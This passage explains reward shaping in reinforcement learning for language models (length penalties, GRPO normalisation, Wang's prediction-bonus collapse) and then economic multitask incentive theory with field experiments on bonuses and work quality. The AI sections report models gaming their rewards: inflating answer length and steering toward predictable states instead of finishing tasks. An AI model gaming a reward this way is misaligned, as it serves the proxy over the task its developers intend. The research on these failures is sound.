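The trained model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of the other agents that used code or visual tools. The bonus may account for only part of this difference, because Feng and colleagues also trained the model on worked examples and controlled which parts of an attempt received credit for the final answer.

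### Penalties on length

A length penalty can correct for a base reward that favours long answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a model that wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. Without a penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as the model exploiting a reward that favoured longer responses. With the penalty, both parts grew at a reasonable pace and the answers stayed shorter.

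More often, developers use length penalties to save computation, and the model may then cut reasoning that it needs. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, which found that very small length terms could cause collapse, also tested a simpler penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.3 times the answer's length as a share of the maximum. The penalty applied to both right and wrong answers.

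After 400 steps of training, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%, while the average response had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279. By step 1,200, accuracy had dropped to 68.0% and the average response to 561 tokens.

Training collapsed in all eight cases where the reward for wrong answers varied with their exact length. It collapsed in one of six cases where the length term applied only to correct answers or used a simple threshold. At the smallest weights, 0.01 to 0.10, the printed formula rewards longer wrong answers more, although the term is described in the text as a length penalty. The simpler penalty is unambiguous, so it is better evidence that penalising the length of wrong answers is dangerous.

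Accuracy can still end up low when only correct answers earn the bonus. In two runs that used the same bonus and differed only in their random starting conditions, one model ended with 84.4% accuracy and the other with 59.6%. The researchers therefore designed a bonus that adjusts during training. It compares the length of each correct answer with the recent average for correct answers, and its weight falls by 5% when accuracy drops noticeably and otherwise rises by 2%.

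With this bonus, the model used 62% fewer tokens and its average accuracy was 88.4%, almost the same as before training. On the hardest problems, however, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, in part because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer can protect accuracy by giving the length reward a smaller weight. The model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than solving hard problems. In a smaller model trained with the same rewards, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

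Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, compared with 55.4% before training. However, the share of answers that exceeded the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%, compared with 85.6% before training. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect once the length reward depended on correctness.

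### When rewards count only relative to a group

Most of these recent experiments use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by comparing it with the others:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Dividing by the spread, which is the standard deviation, keeps the scores on a similar scale for every question, but it can also cancel the weight a developer gave to an added term.

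In a group of two answers, if one is correct and earns 1 while the other earns 0, their scores are 0.71 and −0.71. If both are wrong but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, the scores are the same, as they would be with a bonus of 0.0001. The bonus therefore affects the model's training as strongly in the second group as a correct answer does in the first.

A small bonus has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, because correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward. If every answer is wrong, only the bonus distinguishes them. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes the collapses after small length terms were added partly to these all-wrong groups. Giving the bonus only to correct answers keeps it from affecting such groups, but it can still dominate groups in which every answer is correct.

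Liu and colleagues describe how adding rewards before normalising them can also lose information. Suppose an answer can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer in a pair earns nothing, the other gets a normalised score of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately and then adding them gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. On AIME, with the length reward for correct answers, this change raised accuracy from 53.3% to 57.7% and reduced the share of answers over the length limit from 29.2% to 12.3%.

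### Why the shaping guarantee weakens

If a developer adds an exact potential-based term and GRPO compares the total rewards of whole answers, the shaping guarantee still holds. All the answers start from the same question, so without discounting the term adds the same amount to each total. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the average, so the term neither harms nor helps the model's learning.

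An added term that is only approximately potential-based loses much of its protection. Normally, a small error in the term is tolerable if the best policy's lead in base reward is large enough, but this may no longer hold when rewards are divided by their spread. Suppose one way of answering succeeds 1% of the time, for a reward of 1, while another never succeeds but always gets a bonus of 0.001. The first has ten times the expected return. But when one answer of each kind is compared, the first fails in 99 pairs out of 100, and the second then gets a normalized score of 0.71.

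The second answer's score averages 0.69, so training strongly favours the way of answering that never succeeds. If we subtract the average but don't divide by the spread, the first answer scores slightly higher on average. Dividing by the spread therefore reverses which behaviour training favours, even though the bonus is much too small to change which one has the higher return.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) produced a failure of this kind in an agent based on Qwen3-4B. The agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a reward of 10 for completing one. At every step, it also predicted some features of its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success. The table gives the average success rate over the last six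 tests during training.

| Prediction bonus | Division by the spread | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

With both the bonus and the division, the agent ended up making perfect predictions but completing almost no tasks. It had drifted towards situations that were easy to predict. This made success rarer, so in more groups every attempt failed and the bonus determined the scores. Reducing the bonus to a tenth of its size did not prevent the collapse, and removing the division afterwards did not reverse it.

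The changes in accuracy telescope, much like a potential-based term, but the theorem doesn't cover this bonus, for two reasons. The accuracy depended on the agent's own predictions, not only on its state. Wang's system also compared the rewards of individual steps instead of adding up the bonus over an attempt before normalising it, so a later loss could not cancel an earlier gain in the same score. Even an exact potential can mislead an agent if training scores each step by its immediate reward, just as it can mislead an agent that plans only one step ahead.

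All eleven runs that kept the prediction bonus and the ordinary division collapsed, across several model sizes, group sizes and weights. Most other versions had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little. Without the division, the bonus neither harmed nor helped. A random bonus that varied as much as the prediction bonus reduced success to 23.4% but did not cause a complete collapse. This suggests that complete collapse also required a bonus the agent could learn to control.

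Removing the division can make results worse. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) prove that dividing by each group's spread speeds up learning under certain conditions. In their experiments, the division improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference for one with 7 billion. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to use software tools, removing the division left it unable to follow the required format at all. Correct formatting was 76.3% under ordinary GRPO and 80.7% when they normalised the rewards separately.

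For Wang's agent, separate normalisation limited the influence of the prediction bonus to its assigned weight and prevented the collapse. However, one run still finished with a success rate of 31.2%, well below the 49.5% that the agent reached with no bonus.

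## What does economic theory predict when one part of a job earns a bonus?

Several of these language models got better at whatever earned a bonus and worse at the rest of the task. Economists have worked out when the same should happen to a paid worker. The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts with a dispute about paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. The model allows for both outcomes, depending on how the tasks interact.

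### The model

A worker puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. The employer gains B(e₁, e₂) but can't observe either effort. It has a performance measure for the first task only:

x = e₁ + ε

Here ε is random error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Pay is linear in the measure, so the worker receives base pay plus b·x, where b is the bonus rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives a reason for making pay linear. A salesperson who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target may delay sales until next month once the target is met or out of reach. Under linear pay, each sale earns the same amount whenever it is made.

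The worker bears a cost C(e₁, e₂), which covers both efforts together and is net of any satisfaction from the work. They also dislike risk, so uncertain pay is worth less to them than its average. The difference is ½rb²σ², where r measures how strongly they dislike risk. The employer ends up paying for this, because base pay has to be high enough for the worker to take the job. Otherwise, base pay only divides the total gain between the two sides. The best bonus rate is therefore the one that maximises

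B − C − ½rb²σ²

If the worker had only one task, worth 1 per unit of effort, and effort e cost them ½e², the best bonus rate would be 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is the worker's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With a perfect measure (σ² = 0), the worker would receive the full value of the work, and with rσ² = 1 they would receive half. With one task, risk is the only reason to set the bonus lower than the full value, and a second task adds another.

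### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

Suppose the worker's effort costs

½e₁² + ½e₂² + k·e₁e₂

If k is positive, the tasks compete, because working on one makes the other more tiring. If k is negative, each makes the other easier, as when marking essays helps a teacher plan the next lesson. Suppose also that the worker starts with a motive of 1 for each task, to which the employer adds bonuses b₁ and b₂. The worker raises each effort until the cost of a little more equals the motive for it:

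e₁ + k·e₂ = 1 + b₁

e₂ + k·e₁ = 1 + b₂

Solving these equations gives

e₁ = [1 + b₁ − k(1 + b₂)]/(1 − k²)

and the same expression for e₂ with the two bonuses swapped. The table shows the efforts (e₁, e₂) for three values of k.

| | No bonus | 0.5 on task 1 | 0.5 on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
| Tasks are independent (k = 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
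| Tasks help each other (k = −0.5) | (2, 2) | (2.67, 2.33) | (3, 3) |

When the tasks compete, the bonus on task 1 halves the effort on task 2, although the worker's motive for task 2 is still 1. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so an employer who measured only total effort would see an improvement. But the worker gives up half a unit of effort on task 2 for each unit added on task 1, so the work is worth less to the employer if effort on task 2 is worth more than twice as much as effort on task 1. When the tasks help each other, the same bonus raises effort on both.

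In the row of four states, a small enough bonus left the best policy unchanged because that policy was much better than any other. But this worker can shift effort by any amount, so a slightly different split is always almost as good as the best one. Even a tiny bonus therefore changes which split is best, though it usually does only tiny harm.

All these figures assume that the original motives stay at 1 once there is a bonus, although pay can itself alter them.

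### The best bonus when only one task is measured

We need some notation to find the best bonus rate for any cost function. B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, and C₁ and C₂ are what that extra effort costs the worker. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast C₁ and C₂ rise as the worker does more of the same task. C₁₂ is how fast C₁ rises with effort on the second task, which is also how fast C₂ rises with effort on the first.

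The worker chooses efforts so that C₁ = b and C₂ = 0. They work on the measured task until the bonus no longer makes a little more effort worthwhile, and on the unmeasured task until a little more would no longer be worth doing for its own sake.

Suppose the employer wants one more small unit of effort on task 1.

1. That unit raises the cost of task 2 by C₁₂. The worker brings C₂ back to zero by cutting effort on task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂.
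2. The employer gains B₁ from the first task and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ on the second.
3. The worker's cost rises by b, since C₁ = b. The change in task 2 costs nothing extra, since C₂ = 0.
4. To get the extra unit, the employer has to raise the bonus rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which adds rσ²b(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) to the cost of risk.

At the best bonus rate, the gain in step 2 equals the costs in steps 3 and 4. Solving for b gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

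b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of more effort on the measured task, after counting its effect on the other task. The best bonus is smaller if the tasks compete for the worker's effort, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger if work on one makes the other easier. The denominator corrects for risk. It grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk, and shrinks if the worker responds strongly to a bonus.

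With the cost function from the example, the formula becomes

b = (B₁ − kB₂) / [1 + rσ²(1 − k²)]

The worker's starting motives don't affect the best bonus rate, because they determine how much the worker does before any bonus but not how effort responds to one. The next table gives the best bonus rate on task 1 when effort on that task is worth 1 and is measured perfectly.

| Value of effort on task 2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0 | k = −0.5 |
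|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

With rσ² = 1, we divide the middle column by 2 and the others by 1.75. Noise brings the bonus closer to zero but never changes its sign. The sign depends only on how the tasks interact and what they are worth.

In the bottom left cell, the employer should charge the worker for measured output to push effort towards the more valuable task, but this is rarely practical. If a worker can lower the measured figure without losing anything, a charge achieves nothing, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best bonus is then zero. The employer would pay no bonus for a useful task even though it could measure that task perfectly.

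### When fixed pay is best

As the tasks compete more closely, a smaller bonus is enough to make the worker abandon the unmeasured one. In the example, effort on task 2 reaches zero when the bonus on task 1 reaches 1/k − 1. This threshold is 1 at k = 0.5, 0.25 at k = 0.8 and 0.11 at k = 0.9. At k = 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the worker doesn't mind how they divide their effort until a bonus on task 1, however small, leads them to put all of it there.

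Holmstrom and Milgrom use this extreme case to explain why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing a remodel on time, though delays are common and unpleasant. The homeowner can check the date but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and cares only about total effort, and that a job done with no attention to quality is worth nothing.

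If a homeowner offers a builder a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into speed and the job is worthless. If there is instead a penalty for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into quality but works less overall. With fixed pay, the builder does as much work as they are willing to do anyway and has no reason to refuse the homeowner's preferred mix of speed and quality. Fixed pay is therefore best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

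The conclusion depends on each assumption. A builder with no motive of their own would do nothing for fixed pay. If fast, careless work still had some value, a large bonus might be better than fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check quality. An employer with even a poor measure of quality can pay for both tasks. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker, the bonus rates must be equal, or the worker will drop one task. Both rates then have to be low, because a high bonus on a noisy measure of quality would expose the worker to too much risk.

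Another remedy is to divide the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer should then give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another, with weak ones. The strong bonuses don't lead the first worker to neglect hard-to-measure tasks, because that worker has none.

The theory also explains why two people doing almost the same job may be paid differently. At the time, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically earned no bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a strong motive to protect it, which a large reward for current sales balances. A salaried manager doesn't have that motive, so the same reward would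 draw their attention away from upkeep and the restaurant's reputation.

### Measures that point the wrong way

So far, the measure has recorded one useful task and missed another, but it may also count useless activity. George Baker analysed this problem in 1992 for workers who learn something about their situation before they act. A salesperson, for example, sees each customer before deciding how hard to sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that we can treat effort in each situation as a separate task, which makes Baker's problem a version of theirs.

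Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version. The employer's aim is worth f₁e₁ + f₂e₂, while the performance measure records g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. The tasks are independent, each costs half the square of the effort, and the worker has no starting motive and doesn't mind risk. The worker then chooses efforts bg₁ and bg₂, so the employer's total gain, less the cost of effort, is

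b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

The best bonus rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²)

If we draw (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) as arrows, the first shows the mix of efforts that serves the aim, and the second shows the mix that the bonus produces. Changing b changes how much the worker does, but not the mix. *Distortion* is the angle θ between the two arrows. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that even the best bonus achieves only cos²θ of the greatest possible gain. This is all of it if the arrows point the same way, half at 45 degrees and none at 90.

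Suppose only the first task has value but the measure counts both equally, so that the angle is 45 degrees. The best bonus is then 0.5. The worker puts as much effort into the second task as into the first, and the employer pays for both. Holmström interprets the second task as manipulation and gives Wells Fargo as an example. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

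Paying for a measure can encourage the wrong decisions even when the measure is closely correlated with the aim. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price both rise and fall with the economy, but earnings reflect only short-term decisions, so a manager paid on earnings has no reason to invest for later. Most of the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested were also closely correlated with the aim but encouraged the wrong behavior.

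Noise reduces the gain further. Budde multiplies cos²θ by a second factor,

1/[1 + rσ²/(g₁² + g₂²)]

A precise but somewhat distorted measure can be better than a very noisy one that has no distortion. If both tasks are worth 1, a perfect count of only the first task yields half of the possible gain, while a measure that counts both tasks equally but has rσ² = 4 yields a third.

Budde also shows that comparing the arrows can mislead when the tasks interact. If useful work and the worthless activity make each other easier, as with k = −0.5 above, the best plan includes one unit of the worthless activity for every two units of useful work. The measure that counts both equally then achieves three quarters of the possible gain instead of half. The test of a measure is how close the resulting efforts are to the best ones, and its direction is only a guide to that.

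### Adding a second measure

When pay depends on two measures, the worker responds to their weighted sum, so the employer can choose the direction of the incentive as well as its strength, as Feltham and Xie showed in 1994. Neither measure has to point towards the employer's aim as long as the weighted sum does. An employer who can choose both weights freely can combine any two measures with different directions to point the incentive anywhere.

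Before any bonus, the worker in the first example already had a weighted sum of motives, with weights (1, 1). A bonus on task 1 changed the weights to (1.5, 1), and a matching bonus on task 2 changed them to (1.5, 1.5), which made them equal again. If the original proportion was right, the second bonus corrected the distortion caused by the first.

Restoring the direction may require changing the old weight too. Suppose a shop assistant can spend effort on selling and on helping customers afterwards, and a unit of either is worth 1 to the shop. Each unit of selling effort adds 1 to the number of sales and 2 to revenue, which includes repeat purchases. Each unit of help adds 1 to revenue. As in Gibbons's version, the tasks are independent and there are no starting motives. There is also no noise. The greatest possible gain, net of the cost of effort, is 1.

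| Bonus per sale | Bonus on revenue | Effort on selling | Effort on help | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first two rows show the best bonus for each measure on its own. If the shop starts with the bonus per sale and adds the revenue bonus that would be best by itself, the gain drops from 0.5 to 0.2, because both bonuses reward selling and the assistant does far too much of it. If the shop keeps the bonus of 1 per sale, the best revenue bonus to add is 0.2, which raises the gain only to 0.6. To reach the full gain, the shop has to change the bonus per sale from 1 to −1, which cancels the excess reward for selling.

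If the bonus per sale had been 2 to begin with, any positive bonus on revenue would have made things worse. The revenue measure is the same in both cases and is better than the sales count, but whether adding it helps depends on the weights already in place.

Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) show in *Balancing Performance Measures* that when measures are noisy, the best weights balance how closely the combined measure matches the employer's goal against the risk it imposes on the worker. A measure that responds more strongly to effort doesn't always deserve a larger weight. In the shop, suppose each measure has an independent error with rσ² = 1. The best plan is then a bonus of 0.5 on revenue and nothing per sale. This plan leaves too little effort on help, but the risk added by a charge per sale would outweigh the benefit of correcting that.

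### When extra information is certain to help

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies a worker with one kind of effort whose pay depends on output. It shows that a further signal lets the employer write a better contract exactly when it carries information about effort that output doesn't already contain. Even a very noisy signal of this kind can make both sides better off, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

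In burglary insurance, for example, good locks may lower the chance of a break-in without affecting how much the burglar takes. If so, a break-in is evidence about the customer's precautions, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore set the same deductible for every break-in and cover the rest of the loss.

The result depends on the employer being free to redesign the contract. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it fails. Sometimes the failure is in a part the repairer can't control, and the employer may be able to find out which part failed. If so, the best contract that gets the same effort pays more when the failure was outside the repairer's control. But if the machine ran for a very long time, the new contract pays less than the old one, whichever part failed. The employer therefore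 can't create the best contract by keeping the old one and adding compensation for bad luck.

Holmstrom's proof starts from the old contract and adds a specific kind of adjustment. For each level of output, pay rises a little after signals that suggest effort and falls a little after signals that suggest the opposite, so average pay at that output stays the same. This strengthens the incentive to work while adding almost no risk. A flat bonus on the signal, set at whatever rate seems reasonable, does not have this property.

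Holmstrom warns that the result may fail if the employer considers only contracts of a certain form, such as linear ones. In the noisy version of the shop, for example, the best linear contract ignores the number of sales, even though that number carries information about selling effort that revenue doesn't. The original result also assumes that we can find the worker's best choice by checking only slightly higher and lower levels of effort, as *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out.

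When a job involves only one kind of effort, a signal can't draw the worker towards the wrong task, and the employer's difficulty is telling effort from luck. The shop didn't have that difficulty, because its measures contained no noise. It lost most of its gain because it added a bonus for revenue, an informative measure, without changing its existing bonus.

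## Does paying for one measure harm the rest of the work?

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for one task lowers effort on another when the two compete for the worker's effort. To test this, researchers need accurate records of the work that earns no bonus. But an employer with such records could reward or punish that work too, which gives workers a reason to keep it up. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) suggest in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that this may be why several studies of piece rates, which pay for each unit produced, found no loss of quality. In the most direct tests, researchers measure quality more closely than the employer does, without telling the workers.

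### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs, such as packing alarm devices or wedging parts into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and recorded who had made it.

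Each worker went through three rounds, which usually lasted a day each. Nothing changed in the first round. In the second, a randomly chosen half received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two groups swapped in the third. In one session, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. On average, the targets were 24% above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

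The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the thank-you letter. The defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that a worker made. Averages in an earlier version of the paper by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) show that the results depended on how the factory normally paid.

| Usual pay | Round | Defect rate | Hours in which workers reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
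| Hourly wage | Before the letters | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| | Thank-you letter | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| | Bonus | 3.2% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | Before the letters | 0.1% | 14.6% |
| | Thank-you letter | 0.1% | 23.2% |
| | Bonus | 0.1% | 30.5% |

Among workers on an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and, by the researchers' estimate, the defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. But the researchers did not randomly assign workers to hourly or piece-rate pay, and the two groups did different jobs. The defect rate in the piece-rate factories was 0.1% from the start, so the jobs there may have been harder to get wrong.

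The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. The 72.4% figure comes from a regression that compares each worker with herself. The average defect rate across all workers rose from 1.2% with the thank-you letter to 1.6% with the bonus, an increase of a third (p = 0.06). The bonus also lasted only a day, and the workers knew this. Hong and colleagues did not work out whether the factories gained or lost. If defects are cheap to fix, an employer might accept a few more in return for 29% more output.

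### A piece rate that reduced errors

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, including John List, who also worked on the factory study, got a very different result. They hired temporary workers for two days to pack letters for a charity's fundraising campaign. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. The workers had to match each letter to its address label, add the right enclosures, and then look up the address in a long list to complete a record. The last step was easy but slow, so workers could pack more envelopes by skipping it.

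| | Hourly wage (35 workers) | Piece rate (31 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per envelope, such as a wrong label | 0.034 | 0.0032 |
| Other packing errors per envelope | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Recording errors per envelope | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The piece rate did not raise output, but the workers who earned it made less than half as many recording errors. They also made fewer critical errors, but this difference was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for the day and the workers' backgrounds. The difference in other packing errors was not significant.

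Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute this to what the workers could infer from the offer. An employer who pays by the envelope has to count each worker's envelopes, and one who does that may well check the contents too. The temporary workers had no other way to tell whether their work would be checked, whereas the factory workers in Fujian presumably knew from experience how little anyone checked.

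The researchers tested this explanation in a laboratory game with students. Some played managers and others played workers, who chose a quantity of 1 or 2 and a quality of 1 or 2. One manager in four could introduce a piece rate for free and always caught low quality, for which the worker paid a fine. The other managers had to pay to introduce a piece rate and never caught low quality. Workers saw the pay scheme but not which kind of manager they had. In one version, a computer chose the pay scheme at random, so workers could learn nothing about the manager from it. The table shows the averages for sessions in which players kept the same role throughout.

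| Who chose the pay scheme | Quantity, flat pay | Quantity, piece rate | Quality, flat pay | Quality, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Manager | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The piece rate raised quantity and lowered quality when the computer chose it, as the multitask model predicts, but it raised both when the managers chose it. Workers were right to be careful when a manager chose the piece rate, because managers who could catch low quality chose it 72% of the time and the others chose it 1% of the time. So people can infer from a manager's choice of pay that the manager can catch low quality, at least in a game designed to reward that inference, but this doesn't prove that the envelope packers did.

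The workers may instead have done better work out of gratitude for generous pay, since the piece rate came to about $10.60 an hour at typical speeds. To test this, the researchers promised another group between $9 and $18 an hour and then paid them $18. These workers made 0.33 recording errors per envelope, compared with 0.52 for a group paid $9, but the difference was not statistically significant. An extra $9 an hour had a smaller estimated effect than a piece rate worth an extra $1.60, so gratitude is unlikely to be the main cause.

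The protection may also wear off, because workers in a permanent job would eventually find out whether anyone checks their work. Those who found that nobody did would be in the same position as the factory workers.

### Bonuses left to the employer's judgement

In a laboratory experiment in Munich, Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, let employers choose between a piece rate and a voluntary bonus. Students played the employers and the workers. A worker chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, at a cost that depended only on the total. The employer earned

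10 × effort on task 1 × effort on task 2

so an even split was best. Twelve units of effort earned the employer 360 tokens if the worker divided them equally, but only 270 if the worker put nine into one task and three into the other.

The employer could see the worker's effort on both tasks, but a binding contract could cover only task 1. Employers could offer a piece rate on task 1 or announce a bonus for good work overall, which they were free not to pay. Each pair met only once and anonymously, so a selfish employer would never pay the bonus, and a worker who expected this would make no effort.

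Employers nevertheless chose the voluntary bonus in 81% of 330 offers. With a piece rate, workers put an average effort of 8.95 into the paid task and 2.75 into the other. With a voluntary bonus, they put in about the same total effort but split it almost evenly. Employers made an average profit of 237 tokens with the voluntary bonus and 67 with the piece rate, and workers also earned more with the bonus.

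Many employers paid generous bonuses for high effort and smaller ones when effort was uneven across the two tasks. On average, each extra unit of total effort raised the bonus by about 12 tokens, and each unit of difference in effort between the tasks lowered it by about 25. But in 45 of the 175 cases where a worker put in at least ten units of total effort, the employer paid no bonus. A quarter of the workers who were offered a voluntary bonus made the minimum effort on both tasks.

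Employers picked the contracts themselves, so those who offered piece rates may have differed from the rest in other ways. They could also see effort perfectly, which few managers can. Even so, workers on a piece rate neglected the second task. Being seen gave them no reason to work harder on it, because the employer had no way to respond.

### Halving a commission

Butschek, González Amor and colleagues (2021), in *Motivating Gig Workers*, studied what happens when an employer weakens an existing bonus. Zalon, a service of the online fashion retailer Zalando, uses freelance stylists to choose outfits for customers, who keep what they like and return the rest. Stylists normally earned 15% of the value of the clothes that customers kept. For their first two months, a random half of 202 new stylists instead earned 7.5% plus €6.50 per order, even if the customer returned everything. The researchers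 set these amounts so that a typical order would pay about the same under either scheme.

They expected the stylists to offer more of their time, because each order now brought a guaranteed income, but to sell less per order. On average, neither the time offered nor the sales per order changed significantly. The estimated increase in time was 6.8%, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

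Before they started, the stylists had answered questions about how much they cared about finding the right style for someone, even if it took a lot of patience. Among the less motivated half, the new pay lowered sales per order by 17% and the repeat purchase rate by 53%. Among the more motivated half, it raised them by 10% and 41%.

The commission seems to have protected quality among the less motivated stylists. They earned it only on clothes that customers kept, so they couldn't earn more by sending careless boxes. Unlike a count of clock modules, this measure covered much of what the company wanted.

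The gain among motivated stylists is harder to explain. Butschek and colleagues' model predicted only that these stylists' sales would fall by less. Afterwards, the researchers suggested that pay less tied to results strengthened the stylists' own reasons for doing the job well. Motivation wasn't assigned at random, but the difference remained after they accounted for other personality traits and ability. In one earlier experiment, financial incentives had more effect on workers with more motivation of their own, but in another they improved performance only among less conscientious workers.

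### Teachers in Kenya and India

Two large trials have tested bonuses for teachers whose pupils do well in exams. In Kenya, teachers in 50 randomly chosen schools could win prizes if their school's exam results were among the best or most improved. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* puts the prizes at 21 to 43% of a typical month's salary. Pupils who missed the exam counted as low scorers, so that teachers couldn't improve the results by keeping weak pupils away. The programme ran for two years from 1998, according to the research network J-PAL.

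In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer found that more pupils took the exams, which was the purpose of the penalty. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on unrelated ones. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare for the tests. The gains disappeared after the programme ended, according to a summary of the paper by the research organisation NBER.

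Scores on the unrelated exams did not fall, so this trial gives no sign that the prizes drew teachers away from other work. Teachers put the extra effort into something that raised the performance measure without producing lasting learning. In the previous section's terms, the problem was a distorted measure rather than competition between tasks.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports better results from a trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to a 2009 Marginal Revolution blog post on the study, also titled *Teacher Performance Pay*. Some schools paid each teacher for the average improvement of their own pupils, and others paid the teachers as a group. After two years, scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher with individual bonuses and 0.16 higher with group bonuses, according to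 J-PAL. An increase of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones. Pupils also did better in subjects for which teachers earned no bonus. As in Kenya, teachers were not present more often, but those who were present taught more and better. Muralidharan (2011) reports in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual scheme were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

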